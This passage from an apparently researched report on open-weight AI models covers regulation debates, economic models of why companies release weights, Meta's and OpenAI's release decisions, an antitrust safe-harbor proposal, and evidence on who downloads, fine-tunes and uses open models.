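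Masnick (2026) makes the most detailed version of the accusation in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, an article for the technology blog Techdirt. He calls safety testing "obviously important" but expects a legal mandate to become an expensive box-checking exercise that only the largest companies can afford. He also questions why Amodei wants to crack down on distillation. Masnick argues that because tests would catch a dangerous ability however the model acquired it, the crackdown adds nothing to safety and only holds back cheaper competitors.

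Amodei's post says he wants the crackdown on distillation to slow authoritarian governments, which could use a powerful model themselves without ever submitting it for testing or publishing it. This is separate from the misuse that testing addresses, so someone could support mandatory tests and reject the crackdown, which would still protect Anthropic's sales. Z.ai's framework is useful evidence that self-interest isn't the only reason to favor stricter rules for open models, because Z.ai publishes its own weights and still argues for stricter thresholds for such models. But Z.ai proposes guidelines for developers to adopt, while Amodei wants a legal requirement.

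### Developers outside the law's reach

A testing law in one country can't stop a developer elsewhere from publishing weights. The Just Security proposal would keep untested foreign models out of the American market, but attackers could still download them. Amodei makes the same objection to a ban on Chinese models. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they would endanger China too.

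Without such cooperation, marginal risk becomes an awkward standard for domestic rules. Now that anyone can download K3.1 Pro, an American company that published an equally capable hacking model would add little to the danger. Blocking the release would therefore do little to protect the public, but allowing it for that reason would in effect let Moonshot set the American standard.

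## The case that companies open models when it pays

Economists who study open-weight releases usually argue that a company gives away a model that was expensive to train because it expects to earn more that way. If they are right, companies will keep releasing new open models only as long as it suits them.

Some open-source advocates worry about this dependence. Chan and Ortutay (2026) quote one who thinks shared access to AI will help protect voting and benefits systems from hackers. But he says only Meta will gain if everyone uses its models, however open they are, and that open-source AI needs support "beyond these corporate interests".

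If a company stops releasing models, users keep the one they have, but it falls further behind newer models each month. A start-up that builds on an open model therefore depends on the developer's future decisions as well as on the current licence.

### What a company gains by giving a model away

The best-documented motive is to sell complements, products that people buy more of when something else becomes cheaper. Free models increase demand for Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's cloud. Alibaba releases Qwen weights and also charges customers to run Qwen on its cloud. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) reviews earlier research on open-source software and finds that most of it gives selling complements as the main reason companies open their code.

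Meta's complement is less direct. It earns its money from advertising, so it gains if better AI keeps people using its apps. Fortune (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" because Meta's business doesn't rely on selling access to models. In August 2026 he published an essay of about 6,500 words supporting open AI. The marketing news site PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in it and no mention of advertising, the business that pays for the models. The omission doesn't prove that his stated reasons are insincere.

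A free model also limits what competitors can charge for a similar one. Zuckerberg has complained that other laboratories' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins", according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article about the low price of Muse Spark 1.1. Advertising revenue lets Meta sell access cheaply, while companies that depend on API fees and subscriptions have less room to cut their prices. But Muse Spark 1.1 was a closed model, so Meta could put pressure on competitors' prices without publishing any weights. This motive alone therefore doesn't explain an open release.

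Outside developers can also improve a company's models. They find faults, write tools and publish methods of fine-tuning, and the company can use this work when it trains the next version. If enough developers adopt the company's formats and tools, these become a standard that its later products already fit. Habibi also cites research on companies that open software to show off their technical skill. A well-known open model may similarly help a company recruit researchers, though outsiders can hardly measure this.

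In return, the company gives up money it could have made by selling access. According to Mozilla figures cited by the Open Source Initiative, open models account for 20% of tokens but only 4% of revenue. On those figures, a token from an open model brings in about a sixth as much as one from a closed model. Some of that revenue probably goes to the companies that host open models, which would leave the developers with even less.

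### The effect of a quality lead

Habibi's formal model begins with a technology company whose language model is better than the best open one. The company owns some of the applications that could use such a model, and other firms own the rest. In each period, the company either opens its model permanently or keeps it closed for one more period and sets a price for access. The other firms then choose between paying for the better model and using the open one for free, and decide how much computing power to use with the model they choose.

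In this model, using a language model improves it. The company's choice determines whose use counts:

- If it opens: next quality = current quality + ψ × the company's computing + φ × outsiders' computing
- If it stays closed: next quality = current quality + ψ × the company's computing

The Greek letters stand for how much each unit of computing improves the model. A company that opens its model gains outsiders' contributions but loses the revenue from selling access. If it stays closed, it keeps that revenue, but firms that won't pay use and improve the open alternative instead. The closed company therefore charges less than the price that would earn the most in the short run, to keep customers from moving to the open model.

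Habibi proves that opening a model is worth more to a company than keeping it closed when its lead over the best open model is below a certain threshold. Customers won't pay much for a slightly better model, so the company loses little revenue by opening it. Above the threshold, the company stays closed. This fits OpenAI's early decision to sell access to GPT-3, which was far ahead of any open model at the time.

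Whether opening a model pays also depends on the company's size, and companies in the middle have the most to gain. A company with few applications of its own gains little from a better model and prefers to sell access. A company that owned most of the applications would improve the model so quickly on its own that outsiders would add little. Even the largest technology companies appear to be in the middle group. In Habibi's patent data, IBM's filings on generating language cover about a quarter of the technical categories involved, and Microsoft's and Meta's cover 12% and 11%.

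In the same model, a company with a large lead earns more when outsiders are bad at improving open models, so it would have a reason to lobby for rules that slow them down, while a company with a small lead would benefit from helping them. This formalizes David Sacks' accusation against Anthropic, but it shows only an incentive, not that any company acts on it. OpenAI had a clear lead over open models in July 2026 and still signed the letter defending them, although signing a letter takes little effort.

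Habibi also compared 86 models using their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning marked out of 100. For every 10 points added to a model's lead over the best open model, it was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. After accounting for that lead, a model's absolute score made almost no difference. Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 20 percentage points more likely to open a model than other for-profit developers, as the theory predicts for companies with many applications.

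These are correlations, and safety concerns could produce the same pattern, because a model well ahead of the open ones may also be more dangerous to release. The theory shows the direction of each effect but not how large a lead has to be before a company closes its model, since Habibi chose the simulation values for illustration. It also leaves out the costs of legal compliance and lawsuits.

### Know-how and the cost of switching

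Customers learn how to work with a particular model, and this can tie them to it even if the weights are free. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how this learning affects openness. The paper's latest version, from November 2026, has three players: an established developer, a business that builds an application on its model, and a new developer that arrives later.

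In the first period, the established developer sets a high or low fee and decides how open to be. The business then decides how much effort to spend adapting the model, and people use the application. In the second period, the new developer offers a competing model at the low fee, and the business stays or switches.

Openness in this model is a scale that covers documentation, tools and licence terms as well as weights. More of it makes the current model cheaper to adapt. It also makes the competitor's model cheaper to adapt later, because the business can reuse published tools and configurations. Know-how has the opposite effect, since a business that has learned where one model fails and how to correct it loses that advantage by switching. When both developers offer the same terms in the second period, the business stays if

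*kQ* ≥ *η*

where *Q* is how much people used the application in the first period, *k* is how much each unit of use teaches the business, and *η* is the developer's openness in that period. The developer can keep its customer by being less open, or by charging less so that the customer uses the model more.

Xu and colleagues find three strategies, which they call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. The table shows the results of their formulas for one set of their illustrative values, with full openness set at 1.5. The values of *k* have no real-world unit.

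| Strength of learning (*k*) | Strategy | First fee | First-period openness | What the business does next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.19 | Harvest | High | 1.5 | Switches |
| 0.19 to 0.24 | Defend | High | 0.32, rising to 0.42 | Stays |
| 0.24 to 0.27 | Dominate | Low | 1.14, rising towards 1.5 | Stays |

When the customer's learning is weak, the developer can't keep the customer cheaply, so it opens its model fully, earns what it can and lets the customer leave. When learning is somewhat stronger, keeping the customer becomes worthwhile, and openness drops sharply. When learning is stronger still, the developer lowers its fee to build up the customer's know-how, and can then be much more open. Stronger lock-in can therefore make a developer either less or more open.

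If a government requires full openness, a developer following Dominate can no longer keep its customer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee and switches to the high one. The business may then adapt the model less at first, even though the model is more open. If that loss exceeds the later benefit of an easier switch, society is worse off, which Xu and colleagues call an openness trap. With the values in the table, the trap occurs only when *k* is above about 0.257, roughly the top third of the Dominate range. The same requirement would change nothing under Harvest and would help under Defend. The trap can also disappear if businesses can carry enough of their know-how to another model.

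The biggest difficulty in applying this theory to open weights is its assumption that the developer controls the price of running its own model. Under Apache 2.0, any inference host could offer the same model for less, so the developer could hardly charge a high fee for a fully open model. It could charge one more easily under a licence like Muse Spark Open's, which makes large hosts negotiate. Xu and colleagues also assume that competing models are about equally capable, so their theory doesn't cover the case where one developer is far ahead, which is the case that matters most in Habibi's theory.

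### Estimating the value of future models

*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses real releases to estimate how much companies value present and future gains. The two University of Florida economists collected data on 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI, from July 2023 to October 2025. They scored each model's openness on its weights, licence, training data and architecture, and on how freely others could fine-tune and run it.

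In their economic model, the owner first chooses how open to make its AI model, and outside developers then choose which model to build on. Attracting more developers improves the owner's next model, which in turn attracts more developers. The owner keeps increasing openness until the cost of opening further equals the current and future gains from doing so.

Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, and conclude that companies open models mainly to benefit later ones. Each additional hundred developers building on a model was associated with a rise of about 0.05 in the quality of its successor, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the median observation was 0.17. The effect is large but statistically weak, and it comes from only 62 pairs of successive models. Qwen was the only owner with a clear short-term gain. For Meta, DeepSeek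 and Mistral, they could not distinguish the short-term gain from zero.

Openness attracted more developers to weaker models than to stronger ones. According to Jamison and Yu's coefficients, the benefit disappears at a quality of about 0.43, and the best model in their data scored 0.575. They suggest that many developers can't run the strongest models on their own machines, so being free to do so is worth less to them. They also find that companies become less open as their models approach the frontier, which agrees with Habibi.

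The conclusion about future gains depends heavily on assumptions. Jamison and Yu couldn't observe what openness costs a company or what the company expects to earn from it in future. They chose costs that made the companies' decisions look profitable, then attributed to the future whatever the short-term gains did not explain. This method assumes, without testing, that the companies were maximising profit, and estimates how large the future gains would have to be for that to be true. All 95 models had downloadable weights, so the paper helps explain why some open-weight releases have freer licences or more documentation than others, but offers little evidence on why a company publishes weights at all.

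### A rule for predicting releases

These papers give most of the ingredients of a simple rule, to which the law adds two costs. A company opens a model if

gain from complements + gain from outside improvement > lost access revenue + extra compliance cost + extra expected liability

Every term compares an open release with a closed release of the same model. Pressure on competitors, recruitment and standard-setting count as gains from complements because the company benefits from them through its other products. Expected liability is the chance of paying damages multiplied by the likely amount. The cost of training is not included because the company has already paid it.

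The figures below are invented. They describe an advertising company with many products of its own, a company that makes its money by selling access to models, and a research laboratory that sells nothing.

| Invented figures, $ million | Advertising company | Model seller | Research laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from complements | 90 | 20 | 0 |
| Gain from outside improvement | 40 | 30 | 5 |
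| Lost access revenue | 80 | 200 | 0 |
| Extra compliance cost of opening | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Extra expected liability of opening | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| Net gain from opening | 25 | −175 | 3 |
| Value of a closed release | 100 | 250 | 0 |
| Value of an open release | 125 | 75 | 3 |
| Closed release after a common cost of 30 | 70 | 220 | −30 |
| Open release after a common cost of 30 | 95 | 45 | −27 |

The advertising company publishes its weights because it gains 130 from opening them and loses 105. The model seller would gain only 50 and lose 225, so it keeps its weights private.

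If a new law made every developer pay 30 for an audit and a safety plan, whether the release was open or closed, the advertising company would still do better by 25 if it opened its model, and the model seller would still do better by 175 if it stayed closed. The cost is the same for both kinds of release, so it doesn't change the difference between them. But the research laboratory has no revenue to cover the cost. Its open release was worth 3 and would now lose 27, so it would release nothing. Even a common cost of 4 would stop it. The cost could also stop a large company from releasing a side project, or deter a developer from training a model in the first place.

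A cost that applies only to open releases, however, can lead a company to keep its model closed. If the law charged the advertising company 30 only when it published weights, its net gain of 25 would become a loss of 5. Laws with the same rules for open and closed releases can also have this effect if open developers have to do more testing to comply.

Lawmakers can also reduce the extra cost of opening a model, or even make opening it cheaper than keeping it closed, by exempting open models from duties that closed ones must meet. The European Union's AI Act has such an exemption, but it does not cover frontier models, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Other economists have modelled how a regulator's definition of openness changes what developers release.

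Outsiders can't see most of the numbers a company would put into this rule, so they can explain any decision afterwards by assuming numbers that fit. The rule is more useful for its predictions, which are that companies will open models that have lost their lead, write licences that protect their remaining revenue, and become less open once they start selling access.

### Meta's turn away from open models and back

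Meta's shifts in policy mostly fit this explanation. When it released the first Llama models in 2023, it didn't sell access to its models and had little revenue to lose. By 2026 it was selling access to Muse Spark. Llama had also received a "middling reaction" from users and in independent rankings, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), which may have made the gains from openness look smaller. Meta didn't give up on openness altogether, since Zuckerberg said at the launch that the Muse family would later include open models.

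The timing of Meta's return to open models in August also fits Habibi's theory, which predicts that a company becomes more willing to open its models when its lead over the best open model shrinks. Two weeks earlier, Moonshot had published Kimi K3, which raised the quality of the best open model and reduced what customers would pay for a closed model of similar ability. Nobody outside Meta knows whether K3 influenced the decision, and Zuckerberg had been arguing publicly for American open models since July.

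*Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) suggests other motives. Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and it needed to regain momentum and reassure investors. Openness also set Meta apart from those competitors and gave it a political argument for government support. *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (Ars Technica, 2026) likewise presents Zuckerberg's essay as an attempt to differentiate the company. All of these could make openness profitable, but calling them complements would stretch the term to cover almost any benefit.

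Meta's choices about which models to release are better evidence. Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer its best model by the time Meta released the weights, and Constantin reported in September that Meta would not say whether it would open the next version, Muse Spark 1.3. The licences follow the same pattern. Meta had little revenue from paid access to Muse Glimmer to protect, and gave it a freer licence than the much larger Muse Spark Open, which came with conditions, according to Chen (2026) in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*.

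A company worried about safety might also hold back its newest models and open older ones. Kitson reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, mentioned both security and performance when discussing the October release. Commercial and safety motives would lead to different decisions about a harmless model that earned a lot of money, because only the commercial motive would be a reason to keep it closed. Meta hasn't provided such a clear case.

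Zuckerberg has also promised that Meta's independent board will approve its safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). That could prevent a dangerous release, but it does not oblige Meta to publish its next model, so developers who depend on Muse have no more certainty about future releases than Llama's users had.

### OpenAI's open models

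OpenAI appeared to move the other way when it released gpt-oss, but it kept its flagship models closed. The gpt-oss models were weaker than those, and developers could already download capable models from DeepSeek and Alibaba for free. OpenAI could not have charged much for models at that level, so it gave up little by publishing them.

OpenAI's gain is harder to see, since it doesn't have a large cloud, chip or advertising business like those that explain other companies' releases. Developers who start with gpt-oss might later pay for OpenAI's stronger models, particularly if some of their know-how carries over, but neither Xu and colleagues nor Jamison and Yu measure this. Altman's remark about being on the wrong side of history suggests reputation or conviction played some part. The rule better explains which models OpenAI was willing to open than why it opened any.

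### Antitrust protection in exchange for releases

If companies open models only when it pays, a government that wants more open models can reward companies for releasing them. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, a policy brief from October 2026, proposes doing this through antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The leading American laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbor to let them cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. Under the brief's proposal, a laboratory that claimed this protection would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each passed an independent risk evaluation.

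The brief attributes the popularity of Chinese models partly to irregular American releases, which developers can't plan around. It predicts that regular American releases would compete well because rival hosts would keep prices low. In the release rule, the safe harbor would count as an extra gain that a company receives only if it opens its model.

The model seller in the table would lose 175 by opening its main product, and legal permission to cooperate is unlikely to be worth that much. An older model would be cheaper to give up. If opening it brought gains of 15 and costs of 35, permission worth more than 20 would be enough. The trade would therefore probably produce older models, which would still help developers who now get nothing from these laboratories. But open models are only about four months behind closed ones, so an American model opened a year after its launch would usually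 be worse than the best Chinese open model. To meet the brief's goal of competing with China, laboratories would have to open models that still earn money.

A law would also have to define "capable", or a laboratory could claim the protection by publishing a model that nobody wanted. If a laboratory's models keep failing the risk evaluation, it either keeps its protection without releasing anything or loses it because its models are dangerous, which is when cooperation on safety might be most useful. A fixed schedule could also pressure evaluators to approve a release that no one could undo.

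A release requirement would cover companies that would otherwise choose not to open their models. *Position* (2025) argues for requiring frontier laboratories to release small "analog" versions of their large models. These would threaten less revenue from paid access than the full models would, but they would also be less useful to businesses that need frontier abilities.

The safe harbor could harm competition. Felstead (2025) supports giving laboratories clearer legal room to cooperate on safety, but identifies output restrictions, market division and information sharing as potential antitrust concerns. Laboratories that met to discuss distillation could also agree on which models to open and how long to wait before opening them, which would weaken the competition that scheduled releases are supposed to create.

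Felstead also argues that fear of antitrust action may deter joint safety testing even when it would clearly benefit the public. If so, there is a case for protecting that cooperation unconditionally. Under the Manhattan Institute's terms, a laboratory that refused to publish its weights would lose the protection for safety work as well.

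## Who uses open-weight models and what they build with them

Nobody has a complete record of who uses open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can count its customers and their requests, but a downloaded model sends no data back to the company that trained it. Researchers rely on partial evidence, such as downloads, the modified versions that people publish, and traffic through the hosts that share their data. These measures often disagree. For example, Meta's Llama models look important in one and no longer appear in another.

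### Downloads

Most download figures come from Hugging Face, which counts any request to its servers for a model's files. The count can overstate use, because it includes people trying out a model and test programs that fetch the same file every night. It can also be far too low, because a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers from its own copy. Lambert and Brand (2026), who track about 1,500 prominent language models in *The ATOM Report*, add that some users download from other sites, such as China's ModelScope.

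By one count, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million, about twice Llama's 476 million. Small models account for much of Qwen's lead. In February 2026, six Qwen models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had about as many downloads as all the tracked models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Automated downloads inflate the figures most for small models such as these.

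National shares of downloads depend on which models researchers count. Chinese models have 56% of downloads in Lambert and Brand's data, which cover only language models. Hugging Face's spring review (2026) covered every kind of model on its site and put the Chinese share at 41% over the previous year. Counts of Qwen downloads differ even more. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Qwen had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta so far that year. Qwen's total averages about 500 million a month, more than three times what Lambert and Brand recorded in February. Fortune's figure may include image and search models that Lambert and Brand leave out, and downloads may also have grown since February.

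*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Kaffee, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzed weekly downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025 and found that Google, Meta and OpenAI had lost much of their early dominance. According to Hugging Face, which draws on the paper's data, independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025.

Downloads are also concentrated in a few models. The 200 most popular, about 0.01% of those on the site, account for 49.6% of downloads, while roughly half of models have fewer than 200 downloads each. By August 2026, 1.5% of models accounted for 99.2% of downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). The Open Source Initiative worries that this concentration carries a few developers' design decisions into much of what other people build.

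The most downloaded models are mostly not the ones lawmakers argue about. Thirteen of the top 25 date from 2022, and none from 2026. One of the 25, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns text into numbers that search software can compare. It had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, more than Lambert and Brand counted for the whole Qwen family in over two years. 腾讯科技 reports in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* that, among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads and those with more than 100 billion for 1%. Site-wide totals are therefore poor evidence about the use of large models such as Kimi K3 or Muse Spark Open.

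AI agents now download models too, which makes it even harder to count the people who use them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, produced 67.8% of the agent traffic to Hugging Face in April 2026, 6.4% in May and 44.4% in July. With swings that large, a few heavily automated users could change a model's monthly download count.

### Published derivatives

Derivatives are better evidence that people are building something, because each uploader has changed the model, or at least its format, and put the result online. Hugging Face identifies derivatives by the parent model that uploaders name in a label. Its August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 2.6 times the total for all Meta's models. Google's models had 82,506. Developers were adding about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day, and by the end of November the total had passed 170,000,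 according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives. In its spring review, Hugging Face counted 113,000, but more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag, so part of the difference may come from how a derivative is defined.

Many derivatives involve no new training. Volunteers had published 28,477 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running compressed models on ordinary computers, and the Qwen team had published another 54. These conversions are useful, but they are not new applications, and many are copies of the same few models. Lambert and Brand exclude them, along with any derivative with five or fewer downloads. On this stricter count, Qwen still accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, and Meta for 11%, so conversions don't explain Qwen's lead.

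American companies also build on Chinese models. 腾讯科技 reports that most of the American open models with more than 100 billion parameters published in the first seven months of 2026 were Chinese models, fine-tuned, compressed or adapted to particular chips. Nvidia and AMD published the most new models of any American companies, over 200 each, and tuned many of them to run well on their own hardware.

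Even a strict count of derivatives includes many models that hardly anyone uses. It also omits those that their makers keep private, which may be the most valuable. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' records has good reasons not to publish the result.

### Tokens and requests

Some hosts publish how many tokens each model processes, which is closer to actual use. OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one account, gave Lambert and Brand monthly figures for its ten most used open models. Chinese models' share of those tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. DeepSeek had 31.1% and the phone maker Xiaomi 27.2%. Meta's share fell from 37.4% to zero within a year because no Llama model was still in the top ten, but developers were still using Llama for about a tenth of new derivatives.

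龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that by mid-2026 the six most popular models on OpenRouter all came from Chinese companies, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 seventh. OpenRouter makes it easy to compare and switch models, so it probably attracts customers who care a lot about price. Its figures also exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they don't show that most of the world's AI use runs on Chinese models.

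Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, found that open models handled nearly a third of the AI requests on its platform in June 2026. That share is higher than Huang's estimate of a quarter of all tokens and Mozilla's of 20%, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Vercel counts requests, and one request can use a thousand times as many tokens as another.

Price probably explains much of this use. In one test of web page design, GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable. UBS analysts, cited by 龙, report that about 60% of companies have limited their AI spending in some way. Many now send simple tasks to cheap models and keep the expensive ones for complex reasoning and important code. The signatories of the industry letter expected this, but it means that open models' share of tokens can overstate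 how much companies rely on them for difficult work.

Figures from hosts also don't count anyone who runs a model privately. This omission is serious because private use is one of the main reasons to want the weights.

### Use inside companies

Researchers could ask companies directly whether they use open models, but the answers would depend on what counts as use. More than 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had verified Hugging Face accounts in early 2026, but an account may belong to a single team that is experimenting. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told congressional investigators that staff had tested or downloaded models made by six or more Chinese companies. It had also deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A survey that asked only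 whether a company used open models would not distinguish DoorDash from a company that had tested one model.

DoorDash gave these details to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China, which published a joint report on 20 November. Over seven months, the committees requested documents and briefings from DoorDash, Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding program Cursor. Their Republican chairs found that American businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models because these were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best closed models. The chairs consider this dependence a security risk and want the United States to develop its own competitive open models.

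The chairs chose the three companies to illustrate that risk and call the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive" (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026), so the cases don't establish how common such use is. But the committees saw internal evaluation records as well as the companies' own statements, so the cases are better evidence than the customer stories AI developers publish.

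US companies used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Anysphere had gone furthest in turning an open model into a product that customers pay for. It built Composer, its specialised coding model, by fine-tuning a large Chinese model instead of training one from scratch, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*.

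Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models in its customer service software. It runs them on a service provider's computers in the United States, which greatly reduces the risk of customer data going directly to China. One model powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another, fine-tuned to summarise support cases and calls, produces about 250,000 summaries a day.

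This activity would barely appear in the public data. Airbnb needs only a few downloads, has no reason to publish its fine-tuned model, and doesn't need OpenRouter to run it. Like DoorDash, it told the committees that it had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, so its use wouldn't appear in spending figures either. A closed model could probably summarise support calls as well. The weights give Airbnb more control over the model and its customers' data, but they may not have made a new kind of product possible.

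Criminals also use open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. The attacker reportedly used an open-source Chinese security-testing program run by a DeepSeek model.

### Research that needed the weights

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) provides the best evidence of work that people could not have done through an API. The team, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), chose eight families of open models that were both popular and strong on a public leaderboard, including GPT-2, two generations of Llama, Mistral and early versions of Qwen. For each family, they reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers that named it in the title or abstract, 557 in all.

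They then removed papers that only mentioned a model, and papers that only studied a model's answers to prompts, since a closed model allows that too. This left 258 papers published between 2019 and 2024, or 242 without duplicates. They recorded a use only if a passage in the paper clearly showed it. Many papers showed more than one use.

| Use | What the researchers did | Share of papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
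| Fine-tuning | Trained the model further for a particular task or field | 67% |
| Examination | Studied its weights or internal calculations | 27% |
| Compression | Made it smaller or less precise so that it needed less computing | 27% |
| Modification | Changed it in other ways, for instance to make it more efficient | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Expanded its general knowledge with a large amount of new text | 8% |
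| Combination | Merged models, or connected a text model to an image model | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measured how well different chips ran it | 1% |

Some closed developers allow limited fine-tuning and examination through their APIs. The other five uses require the weights. For comparison, the team reviewed 137 papers that used closed models and found that researchers did almost nothing with the models except prompt them. None of the papers on GPT-4 or Claude 3 involved fine-tuning those models. The team had to search separately for examples of fine-tuning and found eight, all with older OpenAI models.

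Researchers at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open models on chemistry data, and one of the resulting models beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. Other teams used continued pretraining to improve GPT-2's Spanish and Llama 2's Chinese. In 2021, Stanford researchers used GPT-2, which OpenAI had once hesitated to publish, to demonstrate prefix-tuning, an efficient way to adapt a model without changing most of its parameters. Other researchers could use the technique on better models, and more than 4,000 later papers have cited the work.

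The team selected only papers that needed weights, so the percentages don't show how much AI research needs them. Choosing the most cited papers also favours successful work. Most of the papers are in computer science, where researchers often study the model itself, and relatively few would have led directly to software for the public. Still, the study shows that researchers used weights in many ways that closed developers did not offer. Closed developers could allow more of this through their APIs, but Miller and colleagues think these developers have commercial reasons not to.

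Nearly 90% of the papers had an author at a university, and about half had one at a company. American organisations contributed to 64% of the papers and Chinese organisations to 38%, partly because the sample consists mostly of work in English. At least among highly cited researchers, open models have mainly helped people in the United States and China, which already lead in AI.

### Who can run the models

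The table shows how much memory several models' weights take up at two bytes per parameter and, with strong compression, at half a byte. Long conversations need extra memory, and fine-tuning usually needs much more.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at two bytes each | Memory at half a byte each | What could hold the compressed model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 1.2 GB | 0.3 GB | A phone |
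| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | A laptop |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 62 GB | 16 GB | A desktop computer with a good graphics card |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 234 GB | 59 GB | One large data-centre chip |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 1,632 GB | 408 GB | A server with several such chips |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 billion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | A server full of the largest chips |

Most of the models in the CSET study had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough for a university department to run on one or a few graphics processors. The study is good evidence for the value of releasing models of this size, but weaker evidence for the value of releasing models with a trillion parameters.

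Small models get most of the downloads, partly because of hardware limits. Even among the language models that Lambert and Brand track, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads. Developers also release many more small models, which raises their share. In a comparison cited by Hugging Face of the ten most popular models in each size class, the typical model with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as the typical one above 100 billion. People seem to want large models more than total downloads suggest.

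Small models that run on a phone can reach people who have no signal and so can't use a closed service, whatever its price. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis of the plant from a model on the phone, without a connection.

The largest releases widen access mainly by lowering prices. People who use Kimi K3 through an inference host still need an internet connection and send their data to another company. Running a model of that size requires a powerful server, so mainly organisations that can buy or rent one have full control over the model.

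Volunteers and small companies make large models somewhat easier to run by compressing them. The number of Hugging Face models labelled GGUF, a file format often used for compressed models, rose by 464% in the first seven months of 2026, and people have converted models with as many as 2.8 trillion parameters. Unsloth, which publishes compressed models and versions ready for fine-tuning, was the third-largest source of derivatives in the August report. *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* (Kaffee and Longpre, 2025) argues that these intermediaries increasingly determine which models ordinary developers can use. Kaffee works for Hugging Face, which hosts much of this activity, but the conversion figures support the point.

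### How much depends on large companies

Alibaba's and Meta's models accounted for about 70% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand recorded up to March 2026, and for 80% of the new derivatives in February. Google's Gemma models accounted for roughly another tenth of derivatives over the preceding year. OpenRouter's figures show less reliance on the largest technology companies, since DeepSeek, a much smaller developer, had the biggest share of tokens. In the CSET study, 108 of the 258 papers used Llama models, but the researchers had chosen in advance which model families to include.

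Models published by individuals and loosely organised groups account for about half of all downloads on Hugging Face, but many of these publishers compress or adapt models that a large company trained. For example, a download of Unsloth's version of Qwen counts as a download of an independent developer's model, although Alibaba trained the original. The independent share is therefore a better measure of who prepares models for use than of who pays to train them.

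Some open models come from public institutions. Mozilla describes a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, training data and code. Few groups can use that much computing power, so most developers who want a capable open model will probably keep starting from one that a company chose to publish.

National totals understate how popular American companies' large open models are. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a target for models of similar size and age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached roughly 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 fell well short of theirs. Businesses that want to avoid Chinese models therefore have widely used alternatives, although these may not match the best Chinese models in quality or price.

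A model is harder to replace once it is part of a larger system. DoorDash estimated that replacing one such Chinese model would take six months.

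## Whether open releases cause innovation that would not have happened otherwise

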